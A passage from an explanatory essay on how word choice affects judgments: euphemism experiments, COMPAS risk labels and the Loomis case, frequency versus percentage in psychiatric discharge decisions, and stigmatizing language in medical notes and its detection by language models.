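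In the ordinary game, the dictator can choose any split. Capraro and Vanzo allowed only all-or-nothing choices so that the instructions could differ by a single word. Some dictators chose between "steal" and "don't steal", others between "give" and "don't give", with six verbs tested in all. The payments were real. Half of the versions listed the options in reverse order, which made no significant difference.

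| Verb in the instructions | Name of the selfish option | Gave the money up | Kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| steal | "steal" | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| take | "take" | about 15% | about 85% |
| demand | "demand" | about 15% | about 85% |
| donate | "don't donate" | about 12% | about 88% |
| give | "don't give" | about 9% | about 91% |
| boost | "don't boost" | 5.0% | 95.0% |

Capraro and Vanzo state the percentages for "steal" and "boost", and the approximate ones are calculated from their statistical model. For example, 29.5 per cent of people gave the money up under "steal", which is odds of 0.295 to 0.705, or about 0.42. The model's coefficient for the difference between "steal" and "take" is 0.830, so the odds under "take" were lower by a factor of e^0.830, or about 2.3. That gives odds of about 0.18, or 15 per cent. On average only about 95 people saw each verb, so the differences between the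 middle rows could easily be chance.

The gap between "steal" and "boost" is large, but the two words differ both in harshness and in whether they make keeping the money an action. "Steal", "take" and "demand" do, while with "give", "donate" and "boost", keeping it means declining to act, which people may mind less. Comparing "steal" with "take" is fairer because both describe actions, and roughly twice the share of people gave up the money when the word was "steal".

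Even these two verbs differ in literal meaning. Stealing implies that the money belonged to the other player, whereas the instructions stated only that 50 cents was available. Some dictators may have concluded that they had no right to the money, and others may have thought that the experimenter disapproved of the option because it was called "steal".

Capraro and Vanzo explain the results with a theory of moral preferences. Suppose that J is how right or wrong people consider an option, on a scale from −1 to 1. For each verb, one can calculate

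P = J(giving the money up) − J(keeping it).

According to the theory, a player gives up the money when this difference is large enough to outweigh the cost. Across the six verbs, the pattern of P from the separate group's ratings was very similar to the pattern of generosity. But the raters did not play the game, and the comparison has only six points, so it can't show that the individual players who thought worst of "stealing" were the ones who refused to do it.

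Capraro and Vanzo also suggest that words may matter less when the stakes are very high. A benefits officer who approves a cut has none of their own money at stake. Wording might influence the officer's decision more because there is less self-interest to overcome, or less because the officer must also consider rules, targets and a supervisor, which Capraro and Vanzo's dictators did not have.

### Tone and literal meaning

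Few pairs of terms differ only in tone. Pacific Standard's *Euphemisms Affect Parents’ Attitudes Toward Corporal Punishment* describes an online survey in which 672 adults read about a mother paddling her five-year-old son. They found the paddling most acceptable when the text called it "spanking" and least acceptable when it called it "beating", with "swatting", "hitting" and "slapping" in between. But a beating usually involves more and harder blows than a spanking, so respondents may have pictured different events.

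In *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) argue that framing effects generally occur because people respond sensibly to messages that communicate different information, and a speaker's choice of words is part of that information. In one experiment they review, news reports about an alleged sexual assault presented either the accuser or the accused man as the victim. Participants tended to side with whoever the report called the victim, but the effect was significant only among those who said that language had influenced their judgment. These participants seem to have noticed the word and inferred that the writer had chosen it for a reason.

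Some evidence also points to an effect of tone. Hauser and Schwarz (2023), in *Semantic prosody*, review research on words that seem neutral alone but usually appear with negative ones. "Cause" is an example, since people mostly speak of causing things like problems and accidents. Participants who read about an invented medical outcome called "endocrination" were more likely to assume it was bad if something "caused" it than if something "produced" it. Although the two verbs mean much the same here, a reader who knows how English speakers use "cause" could treat it as a clue, particularly when the outcome is unfamiliar and there are no other clues.

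Telling participants that a coin toss chose the wording would remove most such clues. Flusberg and colleagues describe a similar test of the order of words. People form a better impression of someone when a list of traits begins with a good one, and this happened even when researchers told them that a computer had shuffled the list. Guesses about the writer's motives can't explain that result, so they may not explain every effect of wording either. None of the euphemism experiments described here told participants that the wording was chosen at random.

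Published effect sizes also warrant some caution. Flusberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of studies in which people made moral judgments about the same outcomes described in positive or negative terms. The average effect of the wording was 0.50 standard deviations, but only 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Those experiments concerned gains and losses more than euphemisms, but the same tendency presumably affects research on euphemisms.

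### Whether a daily word still sounds mild

Participants in all these experiments saw a term in only one session. A benefits officer may press the same button forty times a day for years, and there are two opposing views on how that much repetition affects a mild word.

A euphemism may take on the bad associations of the thing it names. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls this the "euphemism treadmill", and a Cato Institute article summarizes the reasoning: people have feelings about the thing, so those feelings soon transfer to its new name. English speakers went from "latrine" to "water closet" to "toilet" to "bathroom". If office terms behave similarly, experienced operators should hear "optimise support package" as "cut the payment", and the phrase would mislead only newcomers and outsiders. But some euphemisms last, such as "sleeping with" someone, which has referred to sex for about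 a thousand years.

The other idea is that familiarity acts as camouflage, because people barely notice a conventional phrase and so don't think about what it refers to. *Contamination and Camouflage in Euphemisms* (McGlone, Beck and Pfiester, 2006) compared the two ideas in a pair of studies, and the results favoured camouflage. The researchers found no sign that familiar phrases such as "use the bathroom" had become unpleasant through use. However, polite words for urination are very different from terms for a missile strike or a benefit cut, and the participants were not professionals.

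Rios and Mischkowski ran the last two of their experiments on torture labels in 2016, about seven years after the Bush administration left office. By then, a long public argument and a critical Senate report should have given "enhanced interrogation" negative associations, but it still sounded milder than "torture". Most members of the public, though, had heard the phrase in the news and had never used it at work.

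The closest evidence on professionals comes from Carol Cohn, who attended a summer workshop on nuclear weapons in 1984 with 47 other college teachers. The instructors included prominent nuclear strategists, and Cohn learned their language. In *Slick 'Ems, Glick 'Ems, Christmas Trees, and Cookie Cutters*, she describes how learning it can make a person's thinking abstract, so that it centres on whether weapons survive instead of whether people do. Her working paper *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* argues that this "technostrategic" language plays a central part in allowing strategists to think and act as they do. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Larkin (2025) takes Cohn to argue that the language let strategists put off grappling with the deadly consequences.

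Cohn's account supports the idea that euphemisms camouflage what they describe. It also suggests that a whole vocabulary may have more effect than any single euphemism, because it determines which questions are easy to ask. But this is one observer's report, and Cohn could not compare the strategists with similar people who had learned plainer terms. People already comfortable with nuclear planning may also have been more likely to join the profession. The same uncertainty applies to the military term for expected civilian deaths.

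Experience might also weaken a euphemism because experienced staff know what the action involves. In Walker's experiments, euphemisms had less effect when people knew the facts. An officer who has spent years taking calls from claimants after a cut knows those facts well, but one who never hears from claimants may learn only that the button closes the case. A study could give new and experienced staff, with and without such contact, identical files with the action randomly labelled "optimise support package" or "cut payment", and later ask what they remembered about the claimants.

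## Risk scores in courts and psychiatry: "high risk", 20 per cent or 20 in 100

The invented benefits screen also showed a number, a confidence of 0.82. Someone has to decide how to express a number like this, even if it seems more neutral than a word like "non-compliant", and in courts and hospitals that choice can affect whether a person goes free. Courts use statistical tools to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, and clinicians estimate how likely a psychiatric patient is to be violent after leaving hospital. The same estimate can reach a judge or clinician as a category ("high risk"), a percentage (20 per cent), a frequency (20 out of 100 similar people) or a success rate (an 80 per cent chance of no violence).

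### How COMPAS arrives at "high"

COMPAS is a risk assessment program that Northpointe first developed in 1998. Criminal justice agencies across the United States use it to help decide where to place offenders and how closely to supervise them. Its recidivism scale estimates the risk of a new arrest. *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study* (Lansing, 2012) describes the version for people on probation in New York. An equation combines a person's age, age at first arrest and how often police have arrested them since with their scores for criminal involvement, substance abuse, and problems with education and work.

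The raw result would mean little to a judge, so the program converts it into a rank. Northpointe took the scores of a large sample of offenders, called the norm group, and divided them into ten bands of roughly equal size, known as deciles. Someone in decile 8 scored higher than about 70 per cent of the norm group. According to the company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), deciles 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

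"High" therefore means high compared with other offenders. The guide warns that if the norm group consisted mainly of people with little risk of violence, someone could get a high score for violence without being very likely to commit any. But the guide is for practitioners, and a judge may see only the bars and the words.

COMPAS also has scales for problems in a person's life. Many of these use "unlikely", "probable" and "highly probable" instead of low, medium and high, which makes them harder to interpret. The cut-offs also vary between scales. A person in decile 5 has a "medium" risk of recidivism, but the same rank is "highly probable" for substance abuse and "unlikely" for financial problems. There may be good reasons for this, since some problems are more common among offenders than others. A reader could easily mistake "highly probable" for a statement of probability, but on the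 substance abuse scale it covers everyone from the fifth decile up. The guide describes the crudest way of reading the chart as "Big bars, bad – little bars, good", which it calls simplistic but a good place to start.

To find out what the recidivism labels mean in practice, Lansing followed 16,303 people who began probation outside New York City in 2009. For some of the deciles, the table gives the share who were arrested again for any felony or misdemeanour within two years.

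| Decile | Label | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 4 | low | 22.8% | 77.2% |
| 5 | medium | 28.1% | 71.9% |
| 7 | medium | 36.4% | 63.6% |
| 8 | high | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| 9 | high | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| 10 | high | 64.1% | 35.9% |

A report could accurately call a man in decile 8 high risk. It could also state that people with his score have a 43 per cent chance of a new arrest within two years, that police arrested 43 out of every 100 such people in that time, or that 57 out of 100 stayed free of arrest. Only "high risk" suggests that he will probably be arrested, although his chance of arrest is below 50 per cent.

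The "high" group as a whole did have a new arrest more often than not, because the higher deciles raise the average. There were 1,694 people in decile 8, 1,797 in decile 9 and 2,031 in decile 10, so the overall rate is

(1,694 × 0.426 + 1,797 × 0.526 + 2,031 × 0.641) ÷ 5,522 ≈ 0.538,

or 53.8 per cent. A judge who knew this average but not the decile would overestimate the man's risk by 11 percentage points. The label also exaggerates some differences and hides others. Deciles 7 and 8 differ by only 6 points but have different labels, while deciles 8 and 10 differ by more than 21 points and share one.

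On this scale, "high" refers to the risk of any new arrest, so it does not mean that a person is dangerous. In Lansing's figures, 2,443 of the 5,522 people in the high group, or 44 per cent, had no history of violence. The scale also substantially overestimated the risk for some people convicted of traffic offences, mostly drink-driving, and for people from their mid-forties onward.

A tool's labels can mislead even if it ranks people reasonably well. Lansing rated COMPAS's accuracy as satisfactory, with an "area under the curve" of 0.71. This means that in a randomly chosen pair of people, one with a new arrest and one without, the person with the new arrest would have the higher score about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

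### What people take the categories to mean

Other tools use the same words for different risks. In the *IPPI-RAT Recidivism Risk Categories*, from a US military tool for cases of violence between partners, "high" appears to mean that about one person in three will be involved in another incident causing physical injury. In New York, a one-in-three chance of a new arrest would be "medium". The military tool's designers may have set a lower threshold because injury is worse than most arrests. That would be a reasonable policy, but it makes the category a judgment about which risks warrant concern as well as an estimate of likelihood. According to *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication*, professionals interpret "high risk" very differently from one another, although many users prefer categories to numbers.

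Laypeople misread risk categories too. In *Communicating violence risk during testimony*, Batastini and colleagues (2019) gave 155 people who had served on criminal juries an expert's assessment of an imaginary defendant. Those who learned only that he was a "medium risk", or only what interventions he needed, severely overestimated how likely he was to be violent. Participants' decisions about his sentence and release did not differ detectably between the formats, but 155 people divided among several formats is too few to rule out a modest effect.

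*Same Score, Different Message* (Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2014) also found that perceptions of a sexual offender's risk depended on how the same Static-99R score was reported. Evaluators can report the score as a category, as a comparison with other offenders, or as the reoffending rate in a sample.

The obvious remedy is to give the number instead of a category. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (2026), which updates a tool for predicting violence by psychiatric patients, argues that the bands low, medium and high may be practical but can hide differences in risk and make predictions less accurate. But the same number can be written as 20 per cent or 20 in 100, and in psychiatry the choice of format seems to have affected decisions more than the category did in the jury study.

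### Clinicians and Mr Jones

Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient, "Mr Jones", from a psychiatric hospital. Some learned that patients similar to him had a 20 per cent chance of committing an act of violence after discharge, and others that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit one. Of those given the percentage, 21 per cent refused to discharge him, compared with 41 per cent of those given the count.

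These professionals, who make or advise on such decisions, would all have known that 20 out of 100 is 20 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to the more frightening mental images that the frequencies evoked. "20 per cent" describes one patient who will probably not be violent, whereas "20 out of 100" describes 20 patients who do commit violence, and it is easy to picture one of them.

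The possibility that the count was more informative doesn't explain this result very well, because both versions referred to patients similar to Mr Jones. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design medical decision aids, points out that "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" leaves out the group the figure applies to. It is clearer to say that "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes" develop it, which is a good reason to prefer frequencies in general.

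Of the three explanations of a label effect, distance fits best. In Webber's experiment, replacing a name with a number may have distanced students from the woodlouse they were about to kill. Here, unusually, the percentage seems to have distanced clinicians from the people Mr Jones might attack, while the count made them feel closer to those people but not to Mr Jones.

Other experiments in the same paper suggest that such effects are hard to remove. Clinicians read summaries of real cases and estimated the likelihood of violence themselves. They gave lower estimates when the answer scale offered finer distinctions among small probabilities, and teaching them how to make these judgments did not eliminate the difference. Clinicians who wrote "10 out of 100" also considered the patient a higher risk than those who wrote "10%", so the format affected people even when they chose the number themselves.

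The size of the effect is uncertain. Clinicians judged Mr Jones on paper, without having to meet him, his family or a future victim. Slovic and colleagues recruited them by post, and in one mailing 409 of 1,487 people (28 per cent) replied, so those who answered may not be typical. Related research was also sparse when *Communicating violence risk*, a thesis on judges' decisions about involuntary commitment, counted only four earlier empirical studies of how risk messages affect decisions or how decision-makers interpret them. John Monahan co-wrote three of those studies.

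### The chance that nothing happens

A report can present the same risk as the probability that a patient will be violent or the probability that the patient will not. Scurich and John (2011), in *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions*, tested whether this choice affects decisions to commit someone to hospital against their will. Participants generally authorized commitment when the report gave a 26 per cent probability of violence, but generally chose release when it gave a 74 per cent probability of no violence. The difference was greatest for moderate risks, where the right decision is least obvious.

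This reversal is larger than the one in the discharge experiment, and the two descriptions are again equivalent. A participant might have taken the choice of figure as a hint, since an evaluator who writes "74 per cent probability of no violence" presumably sees some case for release. In the terms used earlier, the hint would be information or permission. In a real hearing it could be genuine, because an expert for one side has a motive to choose the figure that helps that side. Software has no such motive, but its designers still have to choose one of the two figures, and operators may read a recommendation into that choice.

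### Two people who could be harmed

In most of the experiments described so far, plain or concrete wording made people less willing to harm someone. In the discharge experiment, the more concrete wording roughly doubled the share of professionals who would keep Mr Jones in hospital. Keeping him there is worse for him but more careful towards anyone he might have attacked, so whether this result fits the pattern depends on whose harm is considered.

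Mossman and Hart (1993), in *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?*, distinguish between two possible errors in such decisions, hospitalizing a person who would not have been violent and releasing one who will be. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients like Mr Jones. If it keeps all of them, it prevents violence by 20 and confines 80 who would have hurt nobody. If it discharges all of them, 80 people rightly regain their liberty and 20 commit an act of violence.

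The trade-off can be written down. Let p be the probability of violence, H the harm of releasing someone who then becomes violent, and C the harm of confining someone who would not have been. Refusing discharge causes less expected harm when

pH > (1 − p)C.

With p = 0.2, H must be more than four times C to justify refusing discharge. A clinician who considers an assault ten times as bad as several months of needless confinement should refuse, and one who considers it twice as bad should discharge the patient. The calculation is crude, since it ignores the benefits of treatment and treats all acts of violence as equally serious. Reasonable people can disagree about the ratio, but it shouldn't depend on whether the report gives the risk as 20 per cent or 20 in 100. Unless the two groups of clinicians had very different values, the format changed how much weight some of them gave to each harm.

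The count may have corrected clinicians' judgment rather than distorted it, since those who saw "20 per cent" may have given too little thought to the victims. The experiment can't settle this because it measured only how many clinicians refused, not how they weighed the two harms. It does show that a vivid description can make an operator more concerned about harm to one person without making them more concerned about harm to another.

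The patient is also at a disadvantage whatever the format of the risk estimate. If Mr Jones goes home and attacks someone, everyone can see the mistake and the clinician may have to answer for it. If he stays in hospital but would have been harmless, nobody will find out, because he has no chance to show it. A clinician worried about blame already has a reason to refuse discharge, and wording that brings violent patients to mind adds to it. It might be fairer to also say that 80 of the 100 would harm nobody and that all 100 would lose months of ordinary life if kept in hospital, although no experiment here tested that combination.

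### The cautions in *State v. Loomis*

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to keep risk scores from misleading judges by requiring written warnings alongside them. The defendant, Eric Loomis, had been charged in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high on all three kinds of risk it covered. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and told him that these suggested he was an "extremely high risk to re-offend".

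COMPAS has no "extremely high" category. The judge drew on more than the score, so the phrase isn't necessarily a misreading of the chart, but it shows how easily a relative rank can become an absolute statement about a person.

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated the right to due process, partly because the company kept its method secret. Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis* summarizes the state's reply, which was that Loomis had seen the scores and the answers behind them and could challenge any errors. The court unanimously allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also explain which other factors support the sentence. And as ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported, warnings must accompany the scores. These tell the judge that:

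- the method is proprietary, so the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores;
- the scores rely on data about groups, and can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk;
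- Northpointe developed it to help corrections departments with matters such as treatment and supervision, not for sentencing.

These warnings are all relevant, but none explains what "high" means. A judge could read the whole list and still believe that most people in decile 8 will be arrested again. The warnings also don't quantify the problems they describe, so a judge who reads that some studies have raised questions still can't tell whether to trust the score slightly less or ignore it.

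The court required this wording without testing whether it changes sentences, and the case gives some reason to doubt that it does. The report on Loomis already cautioned that COMPAS should not determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison, yet the judge cited the assessment when ruling out probation. The judge later stated that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a statement from the company that now sells the program, emphasizes that the score did not determine the outcome. If so, a stronger warning would not have changed Loomis's sentence, but a judge's own account is weak evidence of what influenced the decision.

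The closest experiments suggest, though only weakly, that a list of legal cautions has little effect. None of them tested judges or such a list. Instruction did not remove the effect of answer scales on Slovic's clinicians. In the jury study by Batastini and colleagues, adding examples of base rates and visual aids to a numerical estimate made no difference to perceived risk. Stanley and Neck's participants were still lenient towards fraud after learning what the mild label stood for.

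Warnings might also affect some scores more than others. Scurich and Krauss (2013), in *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors’ Decisions*, asked mock jurors whether to confine a sexual offender after a prison sentence. Those who chose confinement found the risk assessment highly acceptable when it indicated high risk and much less acceptable when it indicated low risk, although the assessments were identical in substance. They may have judged the method by whether they liked its result. A judge with the same tendency could use the Loomis cautions to dismiss a low score and overlook them when the score is high. That would be almost the reverse of automation bias, since the judge would follow the tool only when its score supported a decision already made.

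## Medical records: labels that travel from one clinician to the next

A medical record follows a patient for years, and each clinician who opens it reads what earlier ones wrote. Some clinicians use stigmatizing language, meaning wording that discredits, blames or stereotypes the patient. The next doctor may have only a few minutes to decide whether a man who asks for morphine is in severe pain. Two experiments tested how such wording affects practising clinicians, residents (doctors in specialist training) and medical students.

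### Two notes about Mr R

Anna Goddu, Mary Catherine Beach and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University wrote two versions of a chart note about an invented patient. Mr R is 28, has the blood disorder sickle cell disease, and comes to the emergency department (ED) with a pain crisis, for which opioids are a standard treatment. One version was neutral, and the other contained stigmatizing phrases that the team had found in real records at the same medical centre. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* (2018) gives several of the paired sentences.

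| Neutral note | Stigmatizing note |
|---|---|
| He has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and typically needs opioids in the ED | "He is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" |
| "He is in obvious distress" | "He appears to be in distress" |
| His medication at home does not relieve the pain | None of the narcotics "he says he has already taken" has helped |
| His girlfriend is beside him but has to go home soon | His girlfriend is lying on the bed with her shoes on and asks for a bus token |

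The researchers randomly assigned 413 medical students and residents, 54 per cent of those invited, to read one of the notes. Readers of the stigmatizing note averaged 20.3 on a 7-to-35 scale of attitudes towards the patient, and readers of the neutral note averaged 25.1.

The residents, about 180 people, also decided how to treat the pain. They chose a first drug and dose after reading the admitting doctor's entry, then read a nurse's entry from an hour later and chose what to do next, from a stronger dose to sending Mr R home with tablets. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from 2 to 7, with higher scores for stronger treatment. Residents averaged 4.7 after the stigmatizing note and 5.3 after the neutral one. One step on either question is worth one point, so the gap is what one would see if six in ten residents had chosen an option one step weaker. (The journal corrected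 all these averages after publication, and some copies of the abstract still show the old ones.)

Residents had more negative attitudes than students whichever note they read. Despite their greater experience, the stigmatizing note still lowered their scores by 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the students. The researchers suggest that trainees absorb negative attitudes from their seniors, but the study compared people at different stages of training rather than following them over time.

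After making their decisions, participants rated how the admitting doctor seemed to feel about Mr R. Of those who had read the stigmatizing note, 45 per cent thought the doctor's attitude was neutral or positive. The rest, between them, pointed out almost all of the roughly 20 differences in wording. But according to Johns Hopkins Medicine, even trainees who recognized the language as stigmatizing were more likely to think badly of Mr R and to treat his pain less aggressively. They may have recognized it only when the researchers asked, when it was too late to change their answers.

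The two notes are not quite medically identical, although the researchers describe them that way. "Obvious distress" is stronger evidence of pain than "appears to be in distress", and only the neutral note gives the number of crises Mr R has in a year. The stigmatizing note could have influenced residents by giving them different information about his condition, by showing them that a colleague doubted him, or by making them care less about him. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed 20 things at once. Changing only the detail about the shoes on the bed would be a better test, because it has nothing to do with how much pain Mr R is in.

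### "Substance abuser"

Kelly and Westerhoff (2010), in *Does it matter how we refer to individuals with substance-related conditions?*, gave 516 clinicians at two mental health conferences one of two short descriptions of a person. The descriptions differed only in whether they referred to the person as "a substance abuser" or as "having a substance use disorder". Most of the clinicians had doctorates, and 71 per cent of those approached took part. The clinicians rated their agreement with statements about the causes of the problem, the danger the person posed, and whether the person should receive treatment or punishment.

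Clinicians who read "substance abuser" agreed more that the person was to blame and that punitive measures should be taken. The abstract doesn't report the size of this difference, and with 516 people even a fairly small difference could be statistically significant. The two groups did not differ detectably in how threatening they found the person or in how much they saw the person as a victim who needed treatment. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim, made in several later papers, that clinicians are less willing to recommend treatment for a "substance abuser". It doesn't rule that claim out either, because answers to the treatment questions were less consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.64, against 0.80 for blame and punishment), which makes a real difference harder to detect.

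This is a cleaner test of wording than the notes about Mr R, though "disorder" still adds information by suggesting that somebody has made a diagnosis. The clinicians also only rated statements, so we don't know whether those who blamed the person more would have behaved differently in a consultation.

### How often clinicians write this way

Much stigmatizing language is subtler than "abuser". For *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* (2021), Park, Saha and colleagues read 600 notes by 138 physicians at an urban academic medical centre. They found five kinds of negative wording, which cast doubt on patients, expressed disapproval of them, stereotyped them by race or class, presented them as difficult, or stressed the doctor's authority over them. Doctors wrote that patients "claimed" or "insisted" rather than reported. One doctor put quotation marks around a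 woman's "chronic bronchitis", which implies that she doesn't have it, and another quoted a patient as saying that a bandage got "a li'l wet".

The physicians also wrote sympathetically, sometimes about patients who had not followed advice. One noted that a woman had not checked her blood sugar for a month because she had lost her monitor. This is kinder than "noncompliant" and more useful, because the next doctor can order a new monitor. The claimant in case 4471, who missed an appointment because she was in hospital, would benefit from the same kind of explanation.

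Estimates of how common stigmatizing language is depend heavily on which words researchers count. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, used lists of terms to search 48,651 admission notes from one medical centre and found stigmatizing language in 2.5 per cent of them. The share was 6.9 per cent for patients with diabetes and 3.4 per cent for patients with a substance use disorder. Weiner and colleagues found stigmatizing language in 42.8 to 59.1 per cent of notes, depending on the type of note.

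The word "abuse" probably explains much of this gap. Himmelstein and colleagues counted 3,478 uses of it in 6,197 notes about patients with a substance use disorder but classed only 209 of those notes as stigmatizing, so their main figure seems to exclude most of these uses. The word is also hard to avoid because it appears in the official diagnostic codes, so a doctor who records "opioid abuse" may just be using the coding system's term.

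In the admission notes, stigmatizing language was 0.67 percentage points more common for Black patients than for white patients, a relative increase of about 27 per cent. Who wrote the note explained almost none of the variation, so a few hostile clinicians were not responsible for it.

When clinicians copy text from earlier notes, more people read each phrase. Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025), in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, cite research showing that clinicians type only 18 per cent of inpatient progress notes by hand and import or copy most of the rest. If one doctor writes "noncompliant" on Monday and four colleagues copy the paragraph during the week, a reader on Saturday sees the word five times and may think that five people reached the same conclusion. However, none of these studies followed a particular phrase from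 note to note, so we can only infer how far stigmatizing language spreads this way from how much clinicians copy in general.

### Does the wording change what happens to patients?

Bradford, Bratches and colleagues (2024), in *Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes*, examined 221 hospital stays at the University of California Davis Medical Center in 2020 and found stigmatizing language in the records of 64 (29 per cent). After adjusting for differences between patients, they found no significant association between this language and any outcome they examined, though they had expected patients described this way to fare worse. The table gives three of these outcomes. An odds ratio of 1 means no association, and the range in brackets gives the values reasonably compatible with the data.

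| Outcome | Stigmatizing language | No stigmatizing language | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left against medical advice | 17.2% | 8.3% | 1.09 (0.34 to 3.48) |
| Started addiction medication in hospital | 17.2% | 5.7% | 0.99 (0.33 to 2.98) |
| Returned to hospital within 30 days | 10.9% | 25.5% | 0.77 (0.23 to 2.35) |

Before adjustment, patients with stigmatizing language in their notes left against medical advice about twice as often, but were more likely to start medication and less likely to return. Adjusting for homelessness, chronic pain and the use of several drugs removed most of each difference. Bradford and colleagues conclude that the language had no measurable effect on these outcomes.

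This result is a reason to be more sceptical of claims that a single word does great damage. For most of these patients the stigmatizing language was a single word, since 63 of the 66 recorded instances were "abuse" where guidelines recommend "use". If that word had strongly affected care, even a study this small would probably have found some sign of it.

But the study could have detected only a very large effect. Only 24 patients left against advice and 20 started medication. With groups of 64 and 157, the share leaving against advice would have had to rise from about 8 to about 24 per cent for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, and adjusting for other differences makes detection harder still. The ranges in the table therefore include both a tripling of the odds and a fall to a third.

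The design also limits what the study can show about how notes affect readers. The researchers looked for stigmatizing language in admission notes and discharge summaries. Doctors complete a discharge summary at the end of a stay, so its wording can't have influenced whether the patient walked out or started medication during that stay. The researchers did not record who read the notes, how strongly doctors treated pain, or what they thought of the patient. The results are therefore compatible with the Johns Hopkins experiment, where the note changed attitudes and doses. The hospital also had an active addiction service, which may have protected patients from the effects of a badly worded note.

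*Stigmatizing language, patient demographics, and errors in the diagnostic process* (Brooks, 2024) does report an association between stigmatizing language and diagnostic errors, based on a review of hospital records from several sites. According to The Hospitalist, just over 5 per cent of the patients had such language in their notes. The rate was 8.2 per cent among patients with a diagnostic error and 4.1 per cent among the others, and after adjustment the language was associated with roughly double the risk of an error. Brooks counted doubts about credibility, disapproval, stereotypes and descriptions of difficult patients, which are closer to the notes about Mr R than "abuse" is. A doctor who has read that a patient exaggerates might well stop looking for the cause of a symptom.

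The association could also arise even if the words had no effect. A patient whose illness is hard to diagnose may return repeatedly, get frustrated and frustrate the staff, who then write about it. Or a doctor who dislikes a patient may both write a harsh note and examine the patient carelessly. Reviewers looked for stigmatizing language as a secondary task in a study of diagnostic errors, so one judgment could have affected the other. Studies of existing records can't easily exclude these possibilities. The experiments could, but they used invented patients.

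### When a model writes or summarizes the note

Hospitals increasingly use language models to summarize charts and to draft notes, sometimes from a recording of the consultation. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (Sethi, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) warns that these models learn from notes written by people and may reproduce the bias in them. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence. None of the studies described here compared a model's summary with the original chart to see which stigmatizing terms the model repeated, added or removed.

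The nearest evidence comes from a study that Sethi and colleagues describe, in which researchers asked 14 language models 60 clinical questions. Some answers used stigmatizing terms for substance use, and simple instructions based on guidelines from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse reduced this by almost 30 per cent. The models can evidently introduce such terms without copying them from a chart. But these were general questions, and the results may not apply when a model condenses 40 pages about one person.

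A summary could also make a record more stigmatizing without adding any harsh words. Suppose a chart states that a patient has not taken her iron tablets because they make her constipated, and the summary reads "not adherent to iron". The summary is accurate, but it omits the reason, which hinted that another preparation might work. A summary could also shorten "Dr Lee doubts that the pain is severe" to "pain of doubtful severity", which turns one doctor's opinion into a property of the patient. The opposite fault, softening what the source describes, matters more in police reports. These examples are inferred from how summaries work, and researchers would need to compare real summaries with their charts to find out how often such changes occur.

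### How well models detect stigmatizing language

There is much more research on using models to find stigmatizing language. Chen and colleagues tested several on sentences from hospital discharge summaries, all of which contained a suspicious word such as "noncompliant" or "agitated". The model had to decide whether the word was stigmatizing in its context. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that really are stigmatizing) and recall (the share of stigmatizing sentences that the model flags):

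F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Without any examples, the best general-purpose model had an F1 score of 0.858. With 32 labelled examples, the best score rose to 0.901, and a smaller model that the researchers trained on 3,543 labelled sentences reached 0.931. For comparison, a program that flagged every sentence would score 0.78, because 64.4 per cent of the sentences were stigmatizing, giving it a precision of 0.644 and a recall of 1. The trained model performed less evenly across patients of different sex, age and race than general-purpose models given up to 16 examples of each kind of sentence.

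Sethi and colleagues report the highest accuracy. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on about 54,000 intensive care notes, and it correctly classified 97.2 per cent of test notes, about half of which were stigmatizing. In a full set of 288,130 notes from another hospital system, only 0.72 per cent were stigmatizing, and the average of the model's F1 scores for stigmatizing and neutral notes fell to 0.759.

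By a rough calculation, only about one in three of the alerts a doctor receives would be right. Suppose the model catches 97 per cent of the 2,072 stigmatizing notes and wrongly flags 1.3 per cent of the 286,058 others, rates that fit the published scores closely. It would then raise about 2,010 correct alerts and 3,720 false ones, and doctors might soon start dismissing all the alerts.

The model's explanations were not very stable either. When the researchers asked it to explain its decisions on 93 notes that it had flagged but human annotators had labelled neutral, it changed its answer on 45. An addiction specialist agreed with the model on 10 of the 93, so it sometimes found stigmatizing language that the annotators had missed. The most common stigmatizing phrases in the training notes were "etoh abuse" ("etoh" is shorthand for alcohol) and "alcohol abuse", so high accuracy on this task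 doesn't guarantee that a model would detect quotation marks that a doctor used to express scepticism.

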